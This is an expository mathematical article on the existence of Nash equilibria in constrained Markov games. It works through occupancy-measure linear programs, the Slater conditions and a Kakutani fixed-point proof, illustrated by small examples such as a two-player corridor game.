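# Nash equilibria in constrained Markov games: when they exist and why they are hard to compute

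## What a constrained Markov game is and what counts as an equilibrium

A constrained Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting over time in a common environment. Each agent tries to maximise its long-run reward while keeping certain long-run costs, such as collisions, delay or energy use, within set limits. The model combines the multiple agents of a Markov game, or stochastic game, whose theory goes back to Lloyd Shapley, with the limits of a constrained Markov decision process, which has a single agent. The usual solution concept for games is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for each agent such that no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Limits complicate this definition because an agent can switch only to behaviour that keeps its costs within them, and which behaviour does so may depend on what the other agents are doing.

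Many of the standard applications come from communication networks. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, describe mobile terminals that transmit to one base station. Each terminal maximises the information it gets through, subject to a cap on its average transmission power, and its signal interferes with all the others. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, mention an audio application that minimises its losses subject to a maximum delay. Constraints can also come from shared budgets, and Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, list limited bandwidth and the capacity of network links. Other constraints limit collisions between robots or cars. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash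 Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, use the example of a road intersection, where the safety of one car's move depends on what the other cars do, to motivate their work on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error.

### States, actions, costs and limits

The game has $n$ players, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the players observe the current state $s_t$ and simultaneously choose actions, which form the list $a_t$, with one action per player. Player $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ and incurs one or more costs $c_i^j(s_t, a_t)$, where $j$ numbers the costs. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. The game also has an initial distribution $\mu$, which gives the probability of starting in each state, and a threshold $\kappa_i^j$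 for each cost.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the most general kind, a history-dependent policy, the action probabilities can depend on every past state and action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it is the same at every step. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the players' individual probabilities, and this causes much of the difficulty in the subject. For example, if player 1 takes some action with probability 0.5 and player 2 takes some action with probability 0.4, they take this pair of actions with probability 0.2.

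To compare policies one has to turn an endless stream of rewards into a single number. The discounted criterion weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a profile $\pi$ of policies, one for each player, it gives

$$V_i(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C_i^j(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i^j(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

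The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum so that it reads as a weighted average per step, and some authors leave it out. The average criterion gives the distant future as much weight as the present:

$$C_i^j(\pi) = \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_i^j(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The upper limit is there because the running average need not settle down under every policy. With a finite horizon of $H$ steps, the value is simply the expected total $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{i,h}^j(s_h,a_h)\big]$. The right action then usually depends on how many steps remain, so Alatur and colleagues give each player a separate rule for every step. (Much of the older literature has players minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes signs and nothing else.)

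Under any of these criteria, player $i$'s constraints are the inequalities $C_i^j(\pi) \le \kappa_i^j$. These constraints apply to expectations, so a threshold of 0.01 on the average frequency of collisions still allows an unlucky run with many collisions. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) also treats "subscription" constraints, which, like a registration fee for a service, charge a player for the probability with which it plans to use an action in a state, however rarely that state comes up.

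### One player: a linear program over frequencies

With a single player, the index $i$ disappears and the game becomes a constrained Markov decision process, in which the player maximises $V(\pi)$ subject to $C^j(\pi) \le \kappa^j$ for every $j$. Although $\pi$ can be any history-dependent policy, the problem reduces to maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. This is called a linear program, and computers can solve it efficiently.

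The trick is to change the unknowns. Instead of looking for a policy, look for the frequencies with which it visits each state-action pair. These frequencies form the policy's occupancy measure,

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

They are non-negative and add up to 1. The reward is $V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ and the costs have the same form, so everything the player cares about is linear in $\nu$. Not every list of frequencies comes from a policy, though. Play can only be in a state if it started there or arrived there, and so

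$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Any non-negative $\nu$ that satisfies these flow equations comes from some policy. The linear program maximises $\sum \nu\, r$ over all such $\nu$, subject to $\sum \nu\, c^j \le \kappa^j$. A solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = \nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$. If the denominator is zero, any choice of action will do, since play never reaches that state.

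This policy is stationary, and no history-dependent policy can do better. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof. Any policy has an occupancy measure $\nu$, from which the formula just given defines a stationary policy. The state frequencies of both policies satisfy the same system of linear equations, which has exactly one solution because $\gamma < 1$. The two policies therefore visit every state-action pair equally often and have the same rewards and costs.

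For the average criterion, the term with $\mu$ drops out, and the flow equations only require that each state's inflow equal its outflow. Altman and colleagues use this version and assume that under every stationary policy the states split into one recurrent class and possibly some transient states, which play eventually leaves for good. The long-run frequencies then do not depend on where play starts.

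### An example in which the best policy must randomise

The same post has an example with two states, Left and Right, which *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) works out for a discount factor of 1/4. In Left, the agent can stay, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move to Right, for reward 1 and cost 1. Both actions in Right keep the agent there, with reward 1 and cost −1 (a credit) at every step. The expected discounted cost must not exceed 0. Play starts in Left with probability 7/9.

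Let $x$ be the frequency of staying in Left, $y$ the frequency of moving, and $z$ the frequency of being in Right. The flow equations are

$$x + y = \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac79 + \tfrac14 x, \qquad z = \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac29 + \tfrac14 (y+z).$$

The agent maximises $y + z$ subject to $y - z \le 0$. The second equation gives $z = \tfrac29 + \tfrac13 y$, so the cost limit becomes $y \le \tfrac13$. The reward grows with $y$, so the optimum is $y = \tfrac13$, and the equations then give $x = z = \tfrac13$. The optimal policy therefore stays or moves with probability $\tfrac12$ each in Left, and its reward is $\tfrac23$.

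Of the two deterministic policies, always moving earns a reward of 1, but its cost of 1/6 is above the limit. Always staying meets the limit but earns only 2/9, a third of what the coin toss earns. Allowing only deterministic policies also makes the computation harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a given set of limits is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method, whereas the linear program over randomised policies is still easy to solve.

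The optimal policy depends on the starting distribution. Let $\rho$ be the probability of starting in Left. Up to $\rho = 2/3$ the agent can always move. Above that, the optimal probability of staying is $2(3\rho-2)/(3\rho-1)$, which is 1/2 at $\rho = 7/9$, 4/5 at $\rho = 8/9$, and 1 when the start is certain to be Left. The policy changes even though the state Left does not, because the limit applies to an average over all possible starts, and credits from runs that begin in Right offset moves in runs that begin in Left. If the limit applied to each starting state separately, the agent would earn 0 from Left and 1 from Right, or 2/9 on average at $\rho = 7/9$. With the limit on the average, it earns 2/3.

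*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies this dependence on the initial distribution. An unconstrained problem has a stationary policy that is optimal from every start, but a constrained problem has to be solved again whenever the initial distribution changes. To avoid a full re-solve, Tercan and Ozay bound the new optimal value. The tightest bound in their experiments reuses the solution of the dual linear program, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint. That solution stays feasible because the initial distribution enters the program's objective but not its feasible set. In the example, reusing the dual solution from $\rho = 7/9$ gives the bound $3(1-\rho)$, which is the exact optimum for every $\rho \ge 2/3$.

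### Why Bellman's equation is not enough

Bellman's equation is the standard tool for decision problems without constraints. It defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Solving it once gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. This approach fails in the constrained Left–Right example, where the optimal policy is randomized and depends on where the agent starts, so the agent cannot choose its actions from a single table of state values.

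Folding the cost into the reward with a weight $\lambda$ and solving Bellman's equation for $r - \lambda c$ can find the right weight, but it doesn't single out the right policy. In the example, moving is strictly better when $\lambda < 2$, and staying is strictly better when $\lambda > 2$. At $\lambda = 2$, moving yields $1 - 2 = -1$ at once and then 3 per step in Right, a stream worth 1 after discounting. The total is 0, the same as staying forever. Every policy is therefore optimal for $r - 2c$, including "always move", which breaks the limit, so the constraint itself is still needed to select the fair coin. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak accordingly regard Bellman's equations as insufficient for constrained problems, with one player or many, and work with occupancy measures.

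A second oddity, which some people find more disturbing, is that the right action in a state can depend on where the agent started. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example due to Moshe Haviv. The criterion is the long-run average, and the agent must keep the expected frequency of visits to some "bad" states at or below 0.125. From the initial state, the agent moves with probability 0.5 to a region where it visits bad states with frequency 0.2 and earns nothing. Otherwise it moves to a state $y$, where action $a$ leads to a region that pays $10 per step, and action $b$ leads to one that pays $20 per step and has bad visits with frequency 0.1. An agent that starts in $y$ should choose $b$, since 0.1 is within the limit, but an agent that reaches $y$ from the initial state may not, because the overall frequency would be $0.5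 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$.

Chong and colleagues preserve a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The other branch uses up 0.075 of the allowance, so from $y$ onwards the policy is optimal for the same problem with a limit of 0.05. This is mathematically correct, but they grant that it may not satisfy Haviv. Once the agent is in $y$, it knows that it will never see the region with frequency 0.2, yet it cannot take action $b$ because of that region. The complaint seems fair, but it is about constraints on expectations at the start of play, which the games discussed here also have.

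### Equilibrium when players have limits

If every player except $i$ follows a fixed stationary policy, player $i$ faces a constrained Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities, rewards and costs are averages over the other players' random choices. Player $i$ can find its best responses by solving a linear program whose coefficients depend on the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$.

A single linear program no longer works for all players together, even if they share the same reward. Alatur and colleagues point out that treating the players as one agent that chooses joint actions gives a distribution over joint actions, which in general no set of independently randomising policies can reproduce. For example, two cars might need a traffic light to coordinate as the single agent would.

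The policies that player $i$ may use against $\pi_{-i}$ make up its feasible response set,

$$F_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\pi_i : C_i^j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le \kappa_i^j \text{ for all } j\}.$$

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a profile $\pi^*$ such that, for every player $i$, the policy $\pi_i^*$ belongs to $F_i(\pi_{-i}^*)$ and

$$V_i(\pi^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_i \in F_i(\pi_{-i}^*).$$

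At an equilibrium, any change a player could make on its own would either break that player's constraints or fail to raise its reward. The definition in Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also allows history-dependent deviations. This makes no difference in a finite discounted game if the equilibrium policies are stationary, because the deviating player then faces a one-player problem, for which stationary policies suffice. In the broader literature on games with interdependent feasible sets, the same idea is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) uses this term for games with continuous states.

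Algorithms rarely reach an equilibrium exactly. An ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by a permitted deviation. Both *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) and Alatur and colleagues still require the profile to satisfy every constraint in full, so ε allows for lost reward but not for excess cost. For the one-player problem, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* instead accepts a policy whose reward is up to ε below the optimum and whose cost is up to ε over the limit. If the cost measures collisions, such a policy may cause more of them than the limit allows.

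It also matters whom a constraint binds. An individual constraint binds one player only. Its value may still depend on everyone: the delay of the audio application depends on how much traffic the other users send, but keeping that delay down is the audio application's problem alone. A shared constraint binds all players, so that $F_i(\pi_{-i})$ is the set of policies that keep the whole profile within the common limits. Jordan and Kamgarpour trace the individual form to a 1952 paper by Gérard Debreu and the shared form to a 1965 paper by J. B. Rosen. (Many authors write "coupled" for any constraint whose value depends on several players' choices. The word does not settle who must respect the constraint.)

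The two forms can have the same feasible profiles but different equilibria. Under individual constraints, a player may deviate in a way that pushes another player over their limit, whereas shared constraints rule out such deviations. So if all of a game's individual constraints become shared, every existing equilibrium remains an equilibrium and new ones can appear, because players have fewer deviations available. Under individual constraints, the other players may also act in a way that leaves a player with no feasible response. The classical existence proofs exclude this by assuming a Slater condition, which guarantees each player a response that satisfies their constraints with room to spare.

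### The corridor

A game with a single state can show most of these effects. Two players each decide whether to enter a narrow corridor. Player $i$ enters with probability $x_i$. The payoffs and the cost are as follows.

| Who enters | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 | Cost (a meeting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

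Since the state never changes, a stationary policy is just the number $x_i$, and the discounted and average criteria give the same values:

$$V_1 = x_1, \qquad V_2 = (2x_1 - 1)\,x_2, \qquad C = x_1 x_2 \le \delta.$$

Player 1 wants to be in the corridor but must keep the chance of a meeting, $x_1 x_2$, at or below $\delta$, where $0 \le \delta < 1$. Player 2 gains by entering when player 1 is more likely than not to be there, and loses by entering when player 1 is more likely to be away. In the individual version, the limit applies only to player 1. Player 1 may choose any $x_1$ with $x_1 x_2 \le \delta$, and player 2 may choose any $x_2$ between 0 and 1, even one that causes player 1 to violate the limit. In the shared version, player 2 must also keep $x_1 x_2 \le \delta$. Whether the game has an equilibrium depends on $\delta$ and the version.

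## How existence is proved in finite games

An unconstrained discounted game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, a result that dates from the 1960s. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak credit Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz with the first study of finite games with constraints, in 2000. These games also have a stationary equilibrium, provided that each player has a policy that stays strictly within its limits whatever the other players do. If the players care about long-run averages instead of discounted sums, the proof also needs an assumption about how play moves between states.

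Like Nash's own proof, this one shows that the map sending each profile to the players' best responses has a fixed point. A fixed point is a profile that is among its own best responses, so it is an equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which a fixed point exists. Let $K$ be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in ordinary finite-dimensional space, where convex means that $K$ contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Let $\Psi$ assign to each $z$ in $K$ a non-empty convex subset $\Psi(z)$ of $K$. Suppose also that whenever $z^k \to z$ and $w^k \to w$, with each $w^k$ in $\Psi(z^k)$, the limit $w$ is in $\Psi(z)$. Then some point $z^*$ in $K$ satisfies $z^* \in \Psi(z^*)$.

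With constraints, a player's optimal policies may no longer form a convex set, and the condition on limits can fail. Using occupancy measures restores convexity, and the condition on limits holds if players can satisfy their constraints with room to spare.

### One linear program per player

Suppose every player except $i$ has settled on a stationary policy. Player $i$ then faces a constrained Markov decision process with transition probabilities

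$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Averaging player $i$'s rewards and costs in the same way gives $r_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i)$ and $c_i^{j,\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i)$. The player's best responses are the solutions of a linear program over its own state-action frequencies $\nu_i$:

$$\max_{\nu_i \ge 0} \sum_{s,a_i} \nu_i(s,a_i)\, r_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a_i} \nu_i(s,a_i)\, c_i^{j,\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) \le \kappa_i^j \ \text{ for all } j,$$

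together with the flow equations of the one-player problem, in which $P^{\pi_{-i}}$ takes the place of $P$.

Let $\mathcal{O}_i(\pi_{-i})$ be the set of solutions. It is closed and bounded, and it is non-empty if the player has a feasible response. It is also convex, because a weighted average of two solutions satisfies the same linear constraints and earns the same reward.

Optimal policies do not have this property. Consider an agent that starts in state 1, moves to state 2 with probability $p$, and otherwise quits. In state 2 it takes a risk with probability $q$, and then the task ends. The agent earns nothing whatever it does, so every feasible policy is optimal. Its only cost comes from taking the risk, so its expected cost is proportional to $pq$. Suppose the cost limit requires $pq \le 1/8$. The policies $(p,q) = (1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have zero cost, but the policy halfway between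 them, $(1/2, 1/2)$, has $pq = 1/4$, which exceeds the limit.

Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different policy. All visits to state 2 come from the first policy, which never takes the risk there, so the average corresponds to $p = 1/2$ and $q = 0$, which has zero cost. The proof therefore uses a fixed point among occupancy measures. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak point out that the usual search space, the product of the players' sets of stationary policies, is unsuitable when there are constraints.

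### Why the feasible responses must not shrink suddenly

The condition on limits in Kakutani's theorem is a form of upper semicontinuity. A set that depends on a parameter is upper semicontinuous at a parameter value if every limit of points from the nearby sets belongs to the set at that value. Roughly, this means the set cannot suddenly expand when the parameter moves slightly, although it may suddenly shrink. The set is lower semicontinuous at that value if every point in it is a limit of points from the nearby sets, which roughly means it cannot suddenly shrink, although it may suddenly expand.

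The feasible response set $F_i(\pi_{-i})$ is always upper semicontinuous in a finite discounted game, because costs vary continuously with the policies and a limit of numbers that are at most $\kappa_i^j$ is itself at most $\kappa_i^j$. Lower semicontinuity can fail. In the corridor game with $\delta = 0$, player 1 must satisfy $x_1 x_2 \le 0$. If player 2 stays out, player 1 can enter with any probability between 0 and 1, but if player 2 enters with any positive probability, player 1 can't enter at all. Player 1's best responses to $x_2 = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, \dots$ are therefore all 0, while the best response to $x_2 = 0$ is 1, so the condition on limits fails.

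This cannot happen if the feasible response set never shrinks suddenly. Suppose $\nu_i^k$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}^k$ for each $k$, and that $\pi_{-i}^k \to \pi_{-i}$ and $\nu_i^k \to \nu_i$. By upper semicontinuity, $\nu_i$ is feasible against $\pi_{-i}$. Now suppose some other feasible response $\sigma_i$ did better against $\pi_{-i}$. By lower semicontinuity, some responses $\sigma_i^k$, feasible against $\pi_{-i}^k$, would converge to $\sigma_i$. For large $k$ these would earn more than $\nu_i^k$, contradicting the assumption that $\nu_i^k$ is a best response. So $\nu_i$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. Berge's maximum theorem, which Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use at this point, generalizes this argument.

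It remains to prove lower semicontinuity, and this is where the room to spare comes in. Let $\sigma_i$ be feasible against $\pi_{-i}$, perhaps with a cost exactly at the limit, and let $\xi_i$ be a response whose costs are all at least $\eta$ below their limits, with $\eta > 0$. When the others move to a nearby $\pi_{-i}^k$, every cost of either response rises by at most some small amount $\tau_k$. The response $\sigma_i$ may now be over a limit, but player $i$ can repair it by mixing in a little of $\xi_i$. Give the occupancy measure of $\xi_i$ the weight $\lambda_k = \tau_k/\eta$ and that of $\sigma_i$ the rest. Each cost of the mixture is then at most

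$$(1-\lambda_k)(\kappa_i^j + \tau_k) + \lambda_k(\kappa_i^j - \eta + \tau_k) = \kappa_i^j + \tau_k - \lambda_k \eta = \kappa_i^j.$$

As $\tau_k$ goes to zero, so does $\lambda_k$, and the repaired response converges to $\sigma_i$. When $\eta = 0$, there is nothing to mix in that would lower the cost.

In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$, for instance, player 1 can enter with probability 0.5 when player 2 enters with probability 0.2. If player 2 raises that probability to 0.21, the chance of a meeting becomes 0.105. Never entering has cost 0, which is 0.1 below the limit, so the formula gives it a weight of $0.005/0.1 = 0.05$. Player 1 then enters with probability 0.475, and the chance of a meeting falls to 0.09975.

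The argument breaks if even one policy of the other players leaves a player without slack. Jordan and Kamgarpour give the example of two players who choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 subject to $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0$. When $x_2 = \tfrac12$, player 1 may choose any number in the interval, but no choice satisfies the constraint strictly. If $x_2$ is even slightly larger, player 1 must choose $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$, and if it is even slightly smaller, $x_1 \le \tfrac12$.

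From player 1's point of view, the other player's policy is a parameter of a one-player problem. The optimal value and policy of such a problem can jump when any parameter changes, so the difficulty is not specific to games. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, studied these jumps and gave conditions that rule them out when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Altman and Shwartz based their proof for games on earlier work of this kind. Shwartz and Altman (1991) had analysed how the optimal cost and policy of a constrained problem depend on its parameters, by relating several problems to one generic linear program.

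### The two Slater conditions

There are two ways to make "room to spare" precise. The Slater condition allows the slack policy to depend on what the others do. For every player $i$ and every stationary $\pi_{-i}$,

$$\text{there is a } \pi_i \text{ such that } C_i^j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) < \kappa_i^j \ \text{ for all } j.$$

The strong Slater condition requires one policy that works against everything. There is a number $\eta > 0$, and for every player $i$ a policy $\bar\pi_i$, such that

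$$C_i^j(\bar\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le \kappa_i^j - \eta \ \text{ for all } \pi_{-i} \text{ and all } j.$$

In a finite discounted game, the Slater condition also gives a common margin, so the fixed margin $\eta$ is not the important difference. The best margin that player $i$ can secure against $\pi_{-i}$ varies continuously with $\pi_{-i}$, and the possible $\pi_{-i}$ form a closed and bounded set, so if the best margin is always positive, it has a positive minimum. But player $i$ may need different policies against different $\pi_{-i}$ to achieve this common margin.

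For example, suppose player 1 must keep its rate of use of some resource, $x_1$, within $1/4$ of player 2's rate, $x_2$, which gives two constraints, $x_1 - x_2 \le 1/4$ and $x_2 - x_1 \le 1/4$. The Slater condition holds because player 1 can always copy player 2, which makes both costs 0 and leaves a margin of $1/4$. The strong Slater condition fails because any fixed $x_1$ is at least $1/2$ away from 0 or from 1, and $x_2$ can take either value. The example needs two constraints because, with two players and a single constrained cost for player 1, the two conditions are equivalent by the minimax theorem for zero-sum discounted games. In that case, if player 1 can get below the limit against every policy of player 2, some single policy does so against all of them.

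The mixing argument only uses a slack response to one $\pi_{-i}$ at a time, so the weaker condition is enough for existence, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak assume this condition. Readers can't rely on a condition's name to know which one an author means. For example, in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025) call a condition "strong Slater" even though it lets the player's change of policy depend on all players' policies.

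| Source | Name | What the slack policy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak | Slater | Work against the given policies of the others |
| Ni and colleagues | Strong Slater | Work against the given joint policy |
| Altman and colleagues | Strong Slater | Work against all policies, with a fixed margin |
| Singh and Hemachandra | Strong Slater | Work against all policies, with strict inequality |

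Singh and Hemachandra attribute the version with a single policy to Altman and Shwartz, while Jaśkiewicz and Nowak cite the same paper for the version in which the policy may vary. Readers can tell the two versions apart by checking whether the player picks its slack policy before or after it knows the other players' policies.

### The fixed point

Assume for now that play starts in every state with positive probability. Every occupancy measure then gives each state $s$ a total weight of at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s) > 0$, so the formula that recovers a policy from its frequencies never divides by zero. It maps each $\nu_i$ to exactly one policy, which varies continuously with $\nu_i$.

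Kakutani's theorem also needs a convex set $K$ to work in. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak obtain one by first letting the players act as a single agent that chooses joint actions. The occupancy measures of this single agent form a closed, bounded and convex set. Adding up the frequencies over the other players' actions gives a set $\mathcal{M}_i$ of frequencies for player $i$ alone, which is again closed, bounded and convex. It contains every response of player $i$ to every profile of the others. The players in the actual game still randomise independently, and the fictitious single agent serves only to define the space. (Altman and Shwartz simply used all probability distributions over player $i$'s state-action pairs. That works with finitely many states, but not with infinitely many.)

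Now take a list $(\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n)$ with $\nu_i$ in $\mathcal{M}_i$, convert each $\nu_i$ into a policy $\pi_i$, and let every player solve its linear program against the policies of the others:

$$\Psi(\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n) = \mathcal{O}_1(\pi_{-1}) \times \dots \times \mathcal{O}_n(\pi_{-n}).$$

The values of $\Psi$ are non-empty and convex, and the previous steps established the condition on limits, so $\Psi$ has a fixed point $(\nu_1^*, \dots, \nu_n^*)$. The measures that enter $\Psi$ need not be consistent with one another, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ may even give different frequencies for the same state. At the fixed point, however, each $\nu_i^*$ is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi_i^*$ when the others play $\pi_{-i}^*$, and it solves player $i$'s linear program. Hence $\pi_i^*$ satisfies player $i$'s constraints, and no other stationary policy that satisfies them gives player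 $i$ a higher payoff.

In the individual version of the corridor, one can find the fixed point by hand. For $\delta > 0$, player 1's best response is to enter with probability $\min(1, \delta/x_2)$, or with certainty if $x_2 = 0$. Player 2's best response is 0 if $x_1 < \tfrac12$ and 1 if $x_1 > \tfrac12$. At $x_1 = \tfrac12$ player 2 is indifferent, so every $x_2$ between 0 and 1 is a best response. The existence proof still applies, because upper semicontinuity allows the set of best responses to expand suddenly at a single point. If $\delta \le \tfrac12$, the two best responses meet at $x_1 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2 = 2\delta$. If $\delta > \tfrac12$, they meet at $x_1 = \delta$ and $x_2 = 1$.

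Player $i$ cannot gain from deviations that depend on the whole history either. Because the other players' strategies are stationary, player $i$ faces a one-player problem in which every such deviation has a stationary counterpart with the same reward and costs. The fixed point already rules out profitable stationary deviations. If the other players reacted to past play, the current state alone would not determine what player $i$ faces, and this argument would fail.

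### States that play never reaches

The assumption about the starting distribution is restrictive, since many games start in one particular state. If play never reaches some state, the occupancy measures are zero there and the formula for the policy is undefined.

This doesn't matter with a single agent, because any action will do in a state that is never reached, but it can matter a lot in a game. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to enter a market and, if player 1 enters, player 2 decides whether to fight or yield. If player 2's policy is to fight, player 1 stays out, and the state where player 2 decides is never reached. While player 1 stays out, the frequencies of fighting and yielding in that state are both zero, whether player 2's policy is to fight or to yield. But player 1's decision depends on that policy. If we choose player 2's action arbitrarily and pick "yield", player 1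 would rather enter, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

Continuity also fails. In the earlier example with the risky action, the policies $(p,0)$ and $(p,1)$ have nearly the same occupancy measure when $p$ is small, although they prescribe opposite actions in state 2.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak get round the problem by changing the start slightly. They replace $\mu$ by

$$\mu_m = \Big(1 - \frac1m\Big)\mu + \frac1m \tilde\mu,$$

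where $\tilde\mu$ gives positive probability to each state in which the original game never starts. They also change each limit to $(1-\frac1m)\kappa_i^j + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}$, so that the Slater condition survives the change. Each of these games has a stationary equilibrium $\pi^m$, by the argument above. Stationary policies form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of the $\pi^m$ converges to a profile $\pi$. It is feasible in the original game because the costs converge.

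To see that $\pi$ is an equilibrium, suppose player $i$ had a profitable deviation that its constraints allowed. Mixing as before turns this deviation into ones that are feasible in the changed games and earn nearly as much. For large $m$, one of these would beat player $i$'s equilibrium policy, which is a contradiction. The proof therefore uses the slack twice, first to obtain the fixed point and then to pass to the limit. In the market example, the changed game sometimes starts in the state where player 2 decides, so player 2 must pick an action that is good for it there. The limit keeps that choice even though play no longer reaches that state. An earlier proof by Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma handled the ambiguity by grouping policies into equivalence classes, which the positive starting probabilities make unnecessary.

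### What long-run averages add

Under the average criterion, the costs themselves may jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose an agent starts in state A, moves to state B with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and can never leave B. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the agent spends all its time in A. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, it ends up in B and its long-run frequency in A is zero. A cost for being in A would therefore jump at $\varepsilon = 0$, and slack in the constraints would not help. Discounting avoids this. The discounted frequency of A is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, which approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

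Altman and Shwartz rule out such jumps by assuming ergodicity, which means that there is a single recurrent class under every stationary policy. Singh and Hemachandra restate this assumption for games in which one player controls the transitions. The example violates it at $\varepsilon = 0$, where A and B are two separate classes. With a single class, the long-run frequencies in a finite game vary continuously with the policies. The rest of the proof proceeds much as before, using the flow equations for long-run frequencies. The discounted case needs no ergodicity assumption.

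The way of handling unreached states has to change, because a transient state has a long-run frequency of zero wherever play starts. One can instead restart play in a random state with a small probability at each step, which makes all frequencies positive, and then let that probability go to zero. The ergodicity assumption ensures that the long-run frequencies converge.

The main problem without ergodicity is that stationary policies may not suffice. Altman and colleagues note that even in unconstrained stochastic games with average costs, equilibrium policies in general have to depend on the whole history. In *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*, Shimkin proved that zero-sum games with constraints on only one side have a value and optimal strategies under certain recurrence conditions, but the strategies were not stationary. A finite horizon should cause fewer difficulties. Ni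 and colleagues believe that Altman and Shwartz's proof carries over to this case with an adapted sensitivity analysis, though they do not work this out.

### When each player controls its own state

In the games so far, all players observe and jointly influence a common state. Altman and colleagues study a variant with average costs in which each player $i$ has a local state $s_i$. The next local state depends only on $s_i$ and player $i$'s action, and player $i$ doesn't observe the other players' states or actions. The players affect each other only through their costs, which may depend on all local states and actions. Players don't observe their own costs either, because these would reveal information about the others.

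In the mobile-phone example, a phone's local state is the condition of its radio channel to the base station, and only that phone observes this state. A phone can influence its own channel by turning its antenna, but it can't influence another phone's channel.

This structure makes the proof much shorter. The players' states evolve independently, so in the long run the probability of a combination of local states is the product of the individual probabilities. Player $i$'s average cost for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ is

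$$\bar c_i^j(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{s_{-i},\,a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{l \ne i} \nu_l(s_l,a_l)\Big]\, c_i^j(s,a),$$

and the other players enter player $i$'s problem only through their occupancy measures $\nu_l$. (The product formula assumes that the states do not cycle with a fixed period. Two players who both alternate between the same two states and start together would be in the same state at every step, whereas the formula would put them there only half the time.)

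The flow equations in player $i$'s linear program contain only player $i$'s own transition probabilities, so they stay the same whatever the others do. Unvisited states are also no longer a problem. If player $l$'s policy never reaches some local state, the other players cannot force player $l$ into it, so player $l$'s plans for that state cannot affect anyone's decision. Altman and colleagues therefore allow an arbitrary choice there and apply Kakutani's theorem directly to the occupancy measures. Under the ergodicity assumption and the strong Slater condition, they obtain a stationary constrained Nash equilibrium. They also show the converse, that every stationary equilibrium comes from a fixed point of the linear programs, so finding an equilibrium is equivalent to finding a fixed point.

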